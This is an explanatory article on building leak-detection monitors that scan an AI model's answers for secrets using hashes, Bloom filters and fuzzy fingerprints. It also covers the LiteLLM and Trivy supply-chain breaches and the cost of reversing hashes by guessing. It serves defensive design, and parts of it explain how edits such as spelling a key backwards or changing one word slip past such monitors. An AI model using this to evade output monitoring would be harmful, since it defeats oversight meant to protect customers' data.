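# Can a monitor detect leaked secrets without holding them in recoverable form?

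## What is the monitor asked to do, and what does "not recoverable" mean?

A company that lets an AI model work with private data can add a monitor, a second program that reads whatever the model writes and blocks answers that contain protected information. Security engineers call this data-leak detection and have long used it on e-mail, stored files and network traffic. To recognise a secret in an answer, the monitor needs something to compare the answer with. The obvious choice is a list of the secrets, but anyone who stole the list would have them all. The question is whether the monitor could detect the same leaks using a substitute that doesn't reveal the secrets to whoever obtains it.

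An insurer might have an in-house assistant that answers staff questions about claims and runs small jobs on the company's cloud account. It can therefore look up customer records, including names, ID numbers and case notes, and it can reach the access keys for the cloud account. When an employee asks why a payment failed, the assistant might paste a configuration file containing a working key into its explanation, even though nobody intends any harm. The monitor reads the answer before it is sent and returns a verdict: allow, block, or alert a person.

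The insurer owns the secrets and prepares the digests that the monitor stores in their place. Sometimes the owner also runs the monitor, but often an outside vendor does. *Privacy-Preserving Scanning of Big Content for Sensitive Data Exposure with MapReduce* (Liu, Shu and colleagues, 2015) considers an owner with little computing power that hires a provider with a lot of it, and wants to hide the sensitive data both from the provider and from anyone who breaks into the detection system. In that design, the provider does not see the scanned content in plain form either. The insurer's monitor, however, reads every answer as plain text, so it sees any secret the model leaks. Digests can only protect the secrets that have not leaked yet, which on any normal day is nearly all of them.

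### Who might want the secrets

The first adversary is a thief who copies the monitor's stored data and leaves. The thief can then use offline guessing, testing guesses against the stolen digests with no time limit and on any hardware they can afford.

A curious operator is harder to shut out than the thief, because the operator runs the monitor. Liu and colleagues use "honest-but-curious" for a party that follows the procedure but tries to learn what it can, including by running a dictionary of likely values against the digests. The operator has everything the thief has, and also watches live traffic and sees which digests match. An operator may even see secrets without trying to. LiteLLM's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a logging fault in LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests from a company's applications to AI models. Customers can add their own checks, called guardrails, to the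 gateway. If a guardrail returned the whole request as its result, the gateway could log that request with its API keys in plain text, where administrators and anyone with access to the monitoring data could read them without breaking in.

The remaining adversary is a user who can only query the system. This user never sees a digest, but can submit guesses and try to learn from what the monitor blocks. This is online guessing, and the live system can count, slow down or refuse the attempts.

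Liu and colleagues exclude deliberate exfiltration from their design because an insider can encrypt or transform data before sending it. This exclusion is harder to justify for a model, because any user can ask it to spell a key backwards.

### Why a plain list is a poor design

Tools that guard secrets make good targets, as a 2026 attack on Trivy showed. Trivy is an open-source security scanner that software teams run automatically when they build their code. Aqua Security, which makes Trivy, reports in *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) that attackers extracted a privileged access token from the project's build environment in late February. The Trivy team replaced its credentials on 1 March but missed some. On 19 March the attackers used credentials that still worked to publish a malicious release and to redirect 76 of the 77 version tags of the add-on that projects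 on the code-hosting service GitHub use to run Trivy.

Roughly the first half of the planted script's 204 lines collected cloud credentials, access tokens and other secrets and sent them away. The rest was the legitimate scanning code, so users saw a normal scan. On GitHub's own machines, the script also read the memory of the process that runs build jobs and searched it for secrets in the format that process uses. A designer who wants to guard against this kind of theft therefore has to consider what the monitor holds in memory as well as what it writes to disk.

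LiteLLM was one of the projects that ran Trivy. For about 40 minutes on 24 March, PyPI, the public index of Python packages, carried two LiteLLM versions containing a credential stealer that looked for cloud credentials, database passwords and the SSH keys used to log in to remote machines. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that the company believes the compromise came from the Trivy scanner in its build process, but has not yet confirmed this. Customers who used its official Docker image or its hosted service were not affected. SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026) reports an estimate by the security firm CloudSEK that the attack affected 2,500 organisations and more than 430,000 build pipelines, though CloudSEK reconstructed those figures and says they need independent verification. The security company Trend Micro attributes the campaign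 to a criminal group, TeamPCP, that also compromised KICS, a scanner from the firm Checkmarx, so the group appears to target security tools deliberately.

In both attacks the thieves took whatever the tool could reach, which is somewhat different from stealing a monitor's stored list. A closer case is a LiteLLM flaw, made public in April, that let anyone who could reach the gateway read its database without logging in. SecurityWeek's *Fresh LiteLLM Vulnerability Exploited Shortly After Disclosure* reports that the security firm Sysdig saw the first attacks 36 hours after the flaw entered GitHub's public advisory database, and that the attackers went straight to the tables that hold API keys and provider credentials. Sysdig saw no later use of any keys and called the episode "not a confirmed compromise". In *Security Update*, LiteLLM's notice of the flaw, Dholakia and Jaffer write that its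 practical impact depends on configuration, network exposure, database permissions and stored data, of which digests can change only the last.

Encrypting the list gives only limited protection. The monitor must decrypt the list to compare an answer with it, so the key has to be somewhere the monitor can use it. Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* describes a gateway that encrypts the provider keys in its database, but an attacker who takes over the host also finds the decryption key there.

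### Hash, salt and entropy

A cryptographic hash function turns an input of any length into an output of fixed length, and the outputs can be compared without decryption. The owner hashes each secret and gives the results to the monitor, which hashes pieces of the model's answer and looks for equal values. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces 256 bits. For the input "hello", its output begins 2cf24dba in hexadecimal. For "Hello", which differs by a single bit, it begins 185f8db3. IEEE's *Cryptographic Hash Function* calls this avalanche sensitivity. Because of it, comparing hashes shows whether two strings are identical but not whether they are similar.

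The other property that matters here is one-wayness. NIST, the US standards institute, defines this to mean that it is "computationally infeasible" to find an input that produces a given output. That describes the effort needed when the input could be anything. A thief with a short list of candidates can still hash each one and look for a match, and someone who already suspects a particular value needs only one try to confirm it.

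Designers often add a salt to the input before hashing. One of the definitions in NIST's *salt* entry describes it as a non-secret value that usually serves to stop an attacker from reusing the results of earlier computations. If every secret has a different salt, the attacker has to attack each one separately. Password systems work this way because the login identifies the user, and therefore which salt to apply. A monitor that scans free text can't tell whose ID number a string might be, so with a million customers and a million salts, it would have to hash every candidate string a million times. If all the secrets share one salt, the monitor needs only one hash per candidate, and tables the attacker computed for other systems are still useless. But the attacker can then test each guess against every customer at once.

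How easily a thief can guess a secret depends on its entropy. NIST defines entropy as the uncertainty an attacker faces about the value of a secret, measured in bits. A secret with n bits of entropy is as uncertain as a random choice among 2^n equally likely values. A key that a machine draws at random from all 128-bit strings has 128 bits of entropy. A nine-digit ID number has at most about 30, since a billion is slightly less than 2^30. A secret's length and appearance are poor guides to its entropy because entropy depends on what the attacker knows. If the thief has the last four digits of the ID number from an old receipt, 100,000 possibilities remain and the maximum entropy falls to about 17 bits.

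### Recoverable at what cost

"Recoverable" is therefore a matter of price. Suppose a secret has n bits of entropy, all the candidates are equally likely, and testing one guess costs c. A thief who works through the candidates will on average hit the right one about halfway, so the expected cost is

2^(n−1) × c.

The secret is recoverable if someone who holds the monitor's data can do the computation needed to guess it. Each extra bit of entropy in the secret doubles that work. A plain list of secrets requires no guessing, and storing a digest of a guessable secret does not make recovery impossible. When some candidates are more likely than others, a thief can try the likeliest first and usually needs less work.

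Recoverability also depends on time, because some secrets expire. In LiteLLM's second compromise of the year, the time between a leak and its abuse ranged from hours to months. Jensen and Wang (2026) report in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* that a master key went into a public code repository on 27 May. The company removed the file but never revoked the key, and an attacker used it on 10 October, four and a half months later. A malicious release followed on 21 October. Martin (2026) writes in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* that the attacker was trying stolen Amazon cloud credentials within about four and a half hours of the upload. A digest that takes a year to break is good enough for a key that the owner replaces every month, but it does little for a customer's date of birth, which never changes.

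### Two ways to be wrong

Protecting the list is useful only if the monitor still detects leaks accurately. The monitor can err by passing an answer that contains protected data (a false negative) or by flagging a harmless one (a false positive). When leaks are rare, false alarms can far outnumber them even at a low false-positive rate. If the insurer's assistant writes a million answers a month and ten of them leak something, a monitor with a false-positive rate of one in a thousand will raise about a thousand false alarms and catch at most ten leaks.

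Liu and colleagues could tolerate some accidental matches because, in their system, the owner receives the alerts and checks them against the original text afterwards. A monitor that holds up a live conversation must either block based on the digest alone or keep the user waiting for the owner to check the match.

### Four kinds of secret

Secrets differ in how hard they are to guess and in how faithfully a leak repeats them. The insurer has some of every sort.

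| Kind | At the insurer | How hard to guess | How a leak repeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random keys | Cloud access keys, a gateway's master key | Very hard, because a machine drew them at random | Usually character for character, since an altered key no longer works |
| Short structured values | ID numbers, phone numbers, dates of birth | Easy to list, because the format allows few values | The same digits, perhaps with other spacing or punctuation |
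| Long documents | Claim files, contracts, source code | Hard as a whole, though single lines may be stock phrases | Often in part, sometimes with edits |
| Facts or ideas with no fixed wording | A planned merger, a customer's diagnosis | Often easy, because few answers are plausible | In any words and any language |

A password belongs with random keys only if a machine generated it. If a person chose it, it is closer to the short structured values, because people draw on a limited stock of words, names and years. Dates of birth are the weakest entry in the table apart from some of the facts. A century contains about 36,500 days, so a date of birth has roughly 15 bits of entropy even if the thief knows nothing about the customer.

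Real data also mixes these kinds of secret. A customer record at the insurer holds an ID number, several pages of case notes and the fact that the customer has epilepsy. Hashing the whole record gives a digest whose contents nobody can guess, but it matches only if the model repeats the entire record exactly. Hashing each field separately catches the ID number on its own, but it also gives the thief a separate digest to test guesses of the ID number against. If the model writes only that the customer should not drive because of seizures, the answer reveals the epilepsy but may not contain any string from the record.

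## How can a monitor find a secret in running text without keeping a copy?

Suppose a claim file at the insurer contains the ten-word sentence "Claimant reported two earlier seizures while driving before the accident." When asked why the claim is taking so long, the assistant writes, "The file notes that the claimant reported two earlier seizures while driving, so the case went to review." A monitor that compared one hash of the sentence with one hash of the whole answer would miss this leak, because even slightly different inputs have unrelated hashes. It would also miss an answer that repeated all ten words and added one more.

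Monitors therefore hash windows, which are short runs of consecutive words or characters, each starting one word or character after the last. The secret's owner cuts it into windows, hashes them and gives the monitor the hashes. The monitor cuts every answer into windows in the same way, hashes them and checks whether any of the hashes are on its list.

### From text to verdict

Before cutting the text, both sides normalise it, or put it into a standard form, so that trivial differences do not change the hashes. For the claim file, lower case without punctuation is enough. Netskope, which sells leak-detection software, gives the example of changing the phone number 987-654-3210 to 9876543210 before hashing. It puts an example e-mail address into lower case, but tells customers who hash names on their own appliance to capitalise the first letter. Either convention works as long as both sides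 follow it.

With windows of four words, the ten-word sentence gives seven windows and the assistant's 18-word answer gives 15. Four appear in both: "claimant reported two earlier", "reported two earlier seizures", "two earlier seizures while" and "earlier seizures while driving". The monitor has found four of the secret's seven windows, or 57%. It blocks the answer if this score is higher than a threshold the owner has chosen. Without a threshold, it would block many ordinary answers, since a window such as "driving before the accident" could come from any motor claim.

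If the assistant had written "2" instead of "two", three of the four matches would have disappeared and the score would have dropped to 14%. Changing one word prevents a match in every window that contains it. Shorter windows are less affected by edits, but they also turn up more often in harmless text. Shu and Yao (2013), in *Data Leak Detection as a Service*, describe this trade-off for their own system, which uses windows of eight bytes, or eight characters of plain English. In one of their tests, blogging software replaced every space with a plus sign, which lowered the scores because most eight-character stretches of English contain a space.

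The score also depends on what the monitor divides by. Liu and colleagues divide the number of matches by the number of windows in the secret, so one page copied from a hundred-page contract scores about 1%. Shu and Yao divide by the size of the secret or the intercepted network packet, whichever is smaller, so a packet filled with that one page scores close to 100%.

Under Shu and Yao's rule, the owner still has to decide what counts as one secret. A 40-character access key has 33 eight-character windows. If the monitor scores that key alone, a complete leak scores 100%. If the owner pools thousands of keys into one set, the monitor instead divides by the 1,993 windows in a 2,000-character answer, and the same leak scores less than 2%. For keys, it is simpler to use a single window as long as the key and block on one match.

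For long documents, the threshold need not be precise. Liu and colleagues hid ten academic papers in a collection of e-mails and found that any threshold from 0.18 to 0.82 caught every leak without a false alarm. This remained true after they inserted a line-break tag at every new line, but this was a mild edit because it left most of the windows within each line intact.

### Exact data match

ID numbers and card numbers are too short for this kind of scoring, and a pattern alone cannot show whose they are. Kagan, in *DLP Exact Data Match beta now available*, reports that customers of the network company Cloudflare wanted an alert only when one of their own customers' credit cards leaked, not when an employee used a personal card online. Cloudflare therefore added exact data match, a feature that several vendors of data loss prevention (DLP, the trade's name for leak detection) now sell.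 The owner's browser hashes a list of real values before uploading it, and Cloudflare scans traffic for strings with the same hashes.

Microsoft's *Learn about exact data match based sensitive information types* describes a fuller version, which handles tables of up to 100 million records. The owner chooses a primary field with a recognisable format, such as a US social security number. The monitor uses a pattern to find strings in that format, hashes them and looks them up in the hashed table. If one matches, it searches the nearby text for supporting fields. In Microsoft's example, the number 987-65-4320 belongs to Isaiah Langer, born on 05-05-1960, and the monitor looks for his first name, last name and date of birth, separately and in combination. The more of them it finds, the higher its confidence. For a field of several words, such as a street address, it hashes windows of consecutive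 words.

The supporting fields are there to prevent false alarms. If the insurer has a million customers, their numbers make up about one in a thousand of all possible nine-digit numbers, so a nine-digit invoice number has about a one-in-a-thousand chance of matching by accident. Trellix's *Exact data matching* makes the same point about single fields and recommends looking for two or more fields from one record in the same text. Palo Alto Networks' *Enable Exact Data Matching (EDM)* lets the owner set the maximum number of characters between the fields.

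These products appear to use one salt per table rather than one per record. The tool in Microsoft's *Hash and upload the sensitive information source table* turns a whole table into one file of hashes and one file of salt, and the owner can supply a single salt value instead. Cloudflare returns one secret when a customer creates a dataset. Separate salts would make scanning free text too slow. Some tables may have no salt, since Netskope lists salting as optional. McNeill (2020), in *Exact Data Match Upcoming News*, announced salting as an upcoming addition to all Microsoft environments. The monitor needs the salt to hash the text it reads, so a thief who copies everything the monitor uses gets the salt too.

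Netskope promises "zero exposure of raw data" and calls its hashes irreversible. Its sample hash for an e-mail address, presumably a placeholder, is the hash of the word "password" under MD5, an older function. Many people in computer security would recognise it on sight, which shows how much a hash's irreversibility depends on the input.

Some vendors add protection around the hashes. Microsoft recommends hashing the table on one computer and uploading the hashes from another, so that the plain table is never on a computer connected to the internet. Palo Alto Networks' *Exact Data Matching (EDM)* describes a tool that encrypts the hashes before uploading them. However, Broadcom's *FAQ* explains that its Symantec product copies the hashed files to every detection server, which gives an attacker more places to steal them from.

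### Bloom filters

A table with 100 million rows and four fields needs 12.8 gigabytes for its SHA-256 hashes alone. A Bloom filter stores the same set in much less space by accepting some false positives. The filter starts as a row of m bits, all 0. To add a window, the owner applies k different hash functions to it. Each function picks one of the m positions, and the owner sets those bits to 1. To look up a window, the monitor computes its k positions in the same way and checks those bits. If any of them is 0, the owner never added that window. If all of them are 1, the owner probably did, but other windows may have set those bits.

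The false-positive rate follows from how full the filter is. When the owner adds n windows, the hash functions pick a position kn times, and each pick misses a given bit with probability 1 − 1/m. The bit is still 0 at the end with probability (1 − 1/m)^(kn), which is very close to e^(−kn/m). A window that the owner never added gets through only if all k of its bits are 1, and the probability of that is

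(1 − e^(−kn/m))^k.

Shu and Yao give false-positive rates of 25% for a filter with two hash functions, 1.56% with six and 0.10% with ten. These are 1/2^2, 1/2^6 and 1/2^10, the rates the formula gives when half of the bits are 1. A Bloom filter is most efficient when half full, which takes about 1.44k bits per window for k hash functions. The three rates therefore apply to filters of different sizes, with about 2.9, 8.7 and 14.4 bits per window. In a filter of fixed size, adding hash functions lowers the rate only up to a point, because each one also sets more bits to 1. At 8.7 bits per window, the rate is 4.3% with two functions, 1.6% with six and 2.3% with ten.

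Even a false-positive rate of 0.10% is high when the monitor looks up every window. A harmless answer of 2,000 characters will produce about two accidental hits, so a monitor that blocked on a single hit would stop most answers. The owner can require more hits before blocking or use a larger filter. With 30 hash functions and about 43 bits per window, the rate falls to about one in a billion, and the filter is still a sixth of the size of a list of SHA-256 hashes. A filter this compact can cover very large collections, including a model's training text.

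### Fuzzy fingerprints

When a window matches exactly, an outside provider that reads the traffic in plaintext learns that the window is sensitive. Shu and Yao designed fuzzy fingerprints to prevent this, and Shu, Yao and Bertino published the journal version, *Privacy-Preserving Detection of Sensitive Data Exposure* (2015). They aimed to keep the provider's chance of identifying a sensitive value at or below 1/K, where K is the number of candidates it could be.

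The method starts from Rabin fingerprints, which are faster to compute than cryptographic hashes. The 64 bits of an eight-byte window serve as the coefficients of a polynomial. The owner divides this by a fixed polynomial, p(x), that has no factors, and keeps the remainder, which is 32 bits long in Shu and Yao's tests. The procedure then has four steps:

1. The owner computes the fingerprint of every window in the secret and replaces its lowest bits with the results of coin flips. The owner keeps the original fingerprints.
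2. The owner sends the provider the altered fingerprints, the window length, p(x) and the number of random bits, d.
3. The provider computes ordinary fingerprints of the traffic and reports every window whose fingerprint is within 2^d − 1 of an altered one. The true fingerprint is always in this range, so the coin flips do not cause any missed leaks.
4. The owner compares the reported windows with the originals and discards the accidental matches.

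The provider sees a crowd of matching windows and does not know which of them, if any, is the secret. If fingerprints are f bits long and spread evenly, and the traffic contains n of them, the expected size of the crowd around one sensitive fingerprint is

K = n × 2^d / 2^f.

With 32-bit fingerprints, 20 random bits and 2^24 traffic fingerprints (about 16.8 million), K is 2^24 × 2^20 / 2^32 = 2^12, or 4,096. The provider then has at most a 1 in 4,096 chance of picking out the secret.

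When there is less traffic, fewer other windows match by chance and hide the leaked one. In *Data Leak Detection As a Service*, a 2012 technical report on the same system, Shu and Yao needed 26 random bits to get K above 1,500 with roughly 200,000 fingerprints. A monitor that holds back individual answers has far fewer fingerprints in each check. In a 2,000-character answer, with 20 random bits, on average only 0.5 other windows match alongside a leaked one. If the owner confirms the match and has that answer blocked, the provider can often tell exactly which window was the secret.

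Long lists of secrets also make the provider report too many harmless windows. With 20 random bits, only 12 bits of each fingerprint carry information, which allows 4,096 possible values. If the provider compares those 12 bits, as it does under Shu and Yao's scoring formula, a list of 1,000 sensitive windows makes it report about 22% of harmless windows. With the 76,160 sensitive fingerprints that Shu and Yao used in a speed test, it would report practically everything, and the owner would have to do the detection.

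### What Shu and Yao measured

Shu and Yao generated 20,000 fictitious financial records, each with a name, a social security number and credit card details, and had a user upload the whole file to an outside server. The monitor found all 651 packets that contained sensitive data, and each scored above 0.9. As controls, they ran the monitor on half an hour of web browsing by each of 20 people and on 517,424 e-mails from the energy company Enron. No packet in either control scored above 0.05.

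However, Shu and Yao say they obtained these accuracy figures "without the fuzzification phase". The figures show that exact matching of eight-byte windows works when someone leaks an entire file in plain form. The coin flips should not change which leaks the owner confirms, but the published results do not show how many extra reports the owner would have to check.

They also tested whether the owner could reveal only some of the fingerprints, which would leave less for a thief to take. Using the source text of a Wikipedia article as the secret, they found that the number of packets detected fell only slightly when the monitor had 10% of the fingerprints. The technical report explains that each window spans eight bytes, so a tenth of the windows can cover up to 80% of the text. Revealing only a tenth works much less well for short secrets. A 16-digit card number has only nine such windows,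 and if the owner picks 10% of all windows at random, there is a 39% chance of missing all nine.

### How well the crowd hides a secret

The 1/K bound holds only if every window in the crowd is equally likely to be the secret, but the provider can read the windows and discount the implausible ones. One of Shu and Yao's sample records contains the card number 5247328478604466, and every eight-character window within that number is all digits. If one in a thousand windows of ordinary traffic is also all digits, only about four of the other 4,095 candidates look plausible, and the provider's chance of picking out the secret rises from 1 in 4,096 to about 1 in 5.

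Shu and Yao acknowledge in the technical report that a provider could use the format of the data in this way. They reply that traffic is diverse, and that an image or a video can look as random as a strong password. Their reply is reasonable for a network link that carries all kinds of files, but an AI assistant mostly writes prose, where eight digits in a row or a piece of an access key are easy to spot.

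Rabin fingerprints are also easier to reverse than cryptographic hashes, although Shu and Yao call the fingerprints one-way. They are linear and p(x) is public, so each bit of a fingerprint depends only on whether a known selection of the window's bits contains an odd or even number of 1s. A thief with a 32-bit fingerprint therefore has 32 simple equations for the 64 bits of the window. About four billion windows satisfy them, and only this ambiguity protects the secret.

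Most of the ambiguity disappears when the text is all digits. In the usual encoding of English text, the byte for every digit starts with the same four bits, so a window of eight digits has only 32 unknown bits. Thirty-two equations in 32 unknowns typically have one or a few solutions, which a computer can find immediately without guessing. Twenty random bits remove 20 of the equations and leave about 24,000 possible eight-digit windows, though a thief can narrow these down by checking which ones match neighbouring windows where they overlap.

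In their later system, Liu and colleagues had the owner choose a new p(x) for each session. They suggest that XORing the data with a secret session key before fingerprinting, which flips each bit of the data where the key has a 1, would help to a similar degree. Because the fingerprints are linear, using the same key on every window changes every fingerprint by the same pattern. Anyone who knows p(x) and can match one window to its fingerprint can work out that pattern and remove it from the rest. The owner could avoid these weaknesses by randomising the low bits of a cryptographic hash instead, since the fuzzy step does not depend on Rabin fingerprints.

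### Shortening the hash on purpose

Storing a shorter hash is a simpler way to make values collide. Shu and Yao consider using 16-bit fingerprints instead of 32-bit ones, but reject the idea because true and false matches would have the same fingerprint and the owner could not tell them apart. However, the provider in their system also reports the matching window, which the owner could compare with the original text. A better argument for their design is that the owner can change the number of random bits without recomputing the fingerprints. A thief learns the same amount either way, since a 32-bit fingerprint with 20 random bits reveals 12 bits about the window, and so does a 12-bit hash.

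Suppose the insurer stores shortened hashes of its million customers' nine-digit ID numbers, and a thief tests all billion possible numbers against them.

| Length of stored hash | Harmless numbers that the monitor flags | Chance that a number matching the stolen data is real |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | About 1 in a million | 99.9% |
| 32 bits | 0.02% | 81% |
| 24 bits | 5.8% | 1.7% |
| 20 bits | 61% | 0.16% |

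The last two columns are related. If there are N possible values, R of them are real and the monitor's false-positive rate is q, the chance in the last column is R / (R + q(N − R)). The same formula applies to a Bloom filter. With a false-positive rate of 0.10%, it would match the million real numbers and nearly a million others, so about half of the thief's matches would be real.

Collisions protect the ID numbers only when they are common enough to overwhelm the monitor with false alarms. An owner who reviews alerts the next day might accept a 24-bit hash with its 5.8% false-alarm rate, but a monitor that has to decide before the user sees the answer can't. The monitor could cut the false alarms by also requiring the customer's surname nearby, but a thief who has a list of names and ID numbers from an earlier breach can run the same check on the stolen data.

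## When can a stored hash be undone by guessing?

A monitor that works on its own must hold everything it needs to test whether a string is protected. A thief who copies the program and its data can run the same test on any string. The thief doesn't need to reverse the hash function, so making it harder to reverse doesn't help. Success depends only on whether the thief can list the plausible values and has the computing power to test them.

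### The best that any digest can do

Cryptographers have studied how little a digest can reveal while still letting someone check a guess against it. In *Towards Realizing Random Oracles*, Canetti imagines that Alice publishes a puzzle in a newspaper with a short string beside it. Readers who have solved the puzzle should be able to check their solution against the string, and everyone else should learn nothing from it. Ideally, the string would tell a reader no more than they could learn by phoning an editor who answers only "right" or "wrong" to each proposed solution, however many times the reader calls.

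An ordinary hash falls short of this because it always gives the same output for the same input. Anyone who sees two equal hashes knows that two records hold the same value. Canetti's digest therefore includes a random number. To store a secret x, the owner picks a random r and keeps two numbers,

a = r² and b = a^h(x),

both calculated modulo a large prime, where h is an ordinary hash function. To test a guess y, anyone can compute a^h(y) and compare it with b. Under strong assumptions about the difficulty of this kind of arithmetic, the pair reveals no more than the editor would.

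The thief can still test guesses. Canetti explains that a digest cannot meet the usual standard for encryption, under which a ciphertext must not help an attacker compute anything about the message, because anyone with the digest and a candidate must be able to tell whether they match. If the hashed value x can only be 0 or 1, the thief can find it with at most two tests. The weaker guarantee is useful only when no single value is too probable.

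*On Obfuscating Point Functions* (Wee, 2005) treats the same problem as hiding the contents of a program that compares its input with one hidden string and outputs 1 if they are equal. An ideal obfuscator would rewrite the program so that reading its code reveals nothing more than running it does. Wee comes close to this by assuming that a certain kind of function can't be inverted much faster than by exhaustive search, and shows that some assumption of similar strength is necessary. Wee notes that an attacker who sees a password obfuscated this way can still run a dictionary attack, but can't do much better. Canetti and Dakdouk, in *Obfuscating Point Functions with Multibit Output*, extend the method to programs that release a stored message when given the right input, and there too an attacker can still try every possible input.

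Even with perfect obfuscation, a thief who stole a copy of the insurer's monitor could therefore use it to test as many guesses as they liked. The insurer couldn't cut them off the way the newspaper editor could by refusing to take more calls.

### What guessing costs

The table uses a speed of 10^10 (ten billion) hashes a second, which is modest for one modern graphics card. Tom's Hardware's *Tests show $30,000 AI GPUs are terrible password crackers* reports that Nvidia's RTX 5090, a gaming card, computed 27.7 billion SHA-256 hashes a second in tests by the security firm Specops. Nvidia's H200, a far more expensive chip for AI data centres, computed 15.1 billion.

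| Secret | Candidates | Time to test them all |
|---|---|---|
| Four-digit PIN | 10^4 | 1 microsecond |
| Date of birth within a century | 36,500 | 4 microseconds |
| Payment card, first six and last four digits known | 10^5 | 10 microseconds |
| Nine-digit ID number | 10^9 | 0.1 seconds |
| Payment card, no digits known | 10^15 | 28 hours |
| Random 128-bit key | 3.4 × 10^38 | 10^21 years |

The third row assumes a 16-digit card number. Six missing digits give a million combinations, but the last digit of a card number is a check digit, which is calculated from the others with a public formula. Only one combination in ten fits that formula, which leaves 100,000.

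Hive Systems' *Are Your Passwords in the Green?* (2026) puts the price of renting an RTX 5090 at about $0.52 an hour. At the speed Specops measured, a dollar buys about 2 × 10^14 guesses, slightly more than 2^47. A secret with 47 bits of entropy therefore costs less than a dollar to recover from a plain SHA-256 hash. One with 57 bits costs several hundred dollars, and one with 67 bits costs several hundred thousand.

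Testing every possible card number costs about $5. But guessing can't feasibly recover randomly generated access keys from plain hashes, with or without a salt.

### Phone numbers and payment cards

Researchers have carried out this attack on hashed phone numbers. Messaging apps look for a user's friends by comparing the user's address book with a list of registered phone numbers, and several, including Threema and Wire, hash the numbers before uploading them to protect them. *Contact Discovery in Mobile Messengers*, by Hagen, Weinert and colleagues, tests how much protection this gives.

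Hagen and colleagues first used public information to narrow the set of possible phone numbers, which an earlier estimate had put at 811 trillion. They counted 758 billion possible mobile numbers from official numbering plans, then reduced that to 353 billion with Google's software for checking phone numbers. Next, they tried to register one number for each remaining combination of prefix and length with WhatsApp and discarded the combinations it rejected as invalid, which left 118 billion numbers. Compared with the earlier estimate, this reduced the entropy of a phone number by nearly 13 bits before they computed any hashes.

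The researchers call hash-based contact discovery "severely broken". Using the password-cracking program John the Ripper and a single RTX 2070 SUPER, a much older gaming card, they searched all 118 billion phone numbers in 134 seconds to reverse 10,000 SHA-256 hashes. Reversing a million hashes took 302 seconds, or 0.3 milliseconds per hash. In an earlier version of their work, a full search took more than 15 hours because the software spent most of its time preparing candidates instead of hashing them. Real searches can therefore be slower than benchmarks suggest, though better software closed most of the gap here.

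They also precomputed tables that let an attacker look up hashes instead of repeating the search. One compressed table took up 30.4 gigabytes and reversed over 99.99% of hashes in less than 50 milliseconds each. A salt would make that table useless, but it wouldn't stop the five-minute search.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, has reached the same conclusion about hashing. In 2012 it published a post by the computer scientist Ed Felten, who wrote that the casual assumption that hashing anonymises data is "risky at best, and usually wrong". When a reader suggested adding a salt, Felten replied that this gives a strong guarantee if the salt is random and the analyst doesn't know it. A monitor that stores its salt beside its hashes meets only the first condition. In 2024 the FTC repeated that attackers can easily reverse hashes of phone numbers and Social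 Security numbers by guessing, because there are so few possible numbers. It added that hash functions still have valid security uses.

The payment-card industry's security standard, PCI DSS, used to accept an ordinary hash as a way of making stored card numbers unreadable. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Do PCI DSS requirements for keyed cryptographic hashing apply to previously hashed PANs?* (2023) explains that any process that hashes card numbers for this purpose after 31 March 2025 must use a keyed hash, which nobody can compute without a secret key. Card numbers that companies had already hashed are exempt. The hash must also cover the entire card number, and the company must manage the key properly, according to the requirement as quoted in *PCI DSS v4.0* by the security consultancy usd.

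The standard has a separate rule for companies that keep both a hash and a shortened version of the same card number, such as its first six and last four digits. A thief with both has only the 100,000 candidates in the table to try. The PCI Security Standards Council's *How can an entity ensure that hashed and truncated versions cannot be correlated?* (2025) says the simplest solution is not to store both. The insurer may find this difficult, because its claims staff see shortened card numbers on screen while its monitor holds the hashes. If those hashes are unkeyed, the insurer appears to need another way to meet the standard.

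### Why password defences transfer badly

Password systems also have to store digests of guessable secrets, and protect them with a separate salt for each user and a deliberately slow hash function. Both defences depend on a login to identify the one digest to check, and a monitor has no login.

Suppose the insurer gives each of its million customers a separate salt. A thief who wants all their nine-digit ID numbers must run a billion guesses for each customer, or 10^15 in total. At 10^10 hashes a second, that takes 28 hours and costs about $14. If all the records shared a salt, it would take 0.1 seconds.

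The monitor, however, would have to hash each of the roughly 2,000 windows in a 2,000-character answer with every salt, which takes two billion hashes. A graphics card could do this in 0.2 seconds, but a processor core that manages ten million hashes a second would need more than three minutes. If the monitor hashes only strings of nine digits, it may have two or three to check in a typical answer, which makes separate salts practical. But separate salts add only $14 to the cost of stealing the whole table, so an owner could reasonably choose one shared salt.

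Slow hashing makes each guess take longer, but it also slows the monitor's check of each window by the same amount. Bcrypt, a common password hash, has an adjustable speed. Hive Systems rented 16 RTX 5090s for $8.54 an hour and measured 138,675 bcrypt hashes a second at a setting that many web applications use. With a shared salt, a thief could test all billion ID numbers on this equipment in two hours for about $17. At a million answers a month, a monitor that checks every window must compute two billion hashes that month, which takes four hours and costs $34 on the same equipment.

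A slower hash would increase the computing time for both sides, but the insurer would still do twice as much hashing every month as the thief needs in total. Slow hashing favours the owner only when the thief has many more candidates to test than the monitor has strings to check. If the monitor hashes only strings in the right format, and each answer contains two nine-digit strings, it computes two million hashes a month and the thief needs 500 times as many. The insurer could then reasonably use a hash that takes one second on one processor core. Testing every ID number would take the thief about 32 years on one core, or 12 days on a thousand. Testing every date of birth would take ten hours on one core.

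### Hashmarks

The password defences do work in one AI safety proposal. Researchers want to know whether language models can answer dangerous questions, such as those about biological weapons or cyberattacks, but a public test with an answer key would teach people the answers. *Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) proposes publishing the questions in plain text and the answers only as hashes. A developer can then hash a model's answers and count the matches without sending the model to anyone.

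Several experts write questions and answers, and hash each answer with its question as the salt. They send the questions and hashes to an auditor, who passes only the questions to the other experts. Those experts answer the questions they feel confident about, hash their answers the same way and send back the hashes. The auditor discards every question that too few experts answered or for which the hashes differ, then publishes the rest. This lets the auditor check that the experts agree without receiving their answers in plain text.

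Bricman proposes hashing with argon2id, which needs a lot of memory as well as time, set to make 128 passes over 100 mebibytes. At this setting, one core of a consumer processor computes about one hash a minute. A developer with 500 questions and one answer to each would need about eight hours to hash them all on one core. An attacker with a list of a million chemical names would need nearly two years to try them all on one question with one core, or 17 hours with a thousand cores. The insurer's monitor would need 33 hours on one core to check every window of a single answer.

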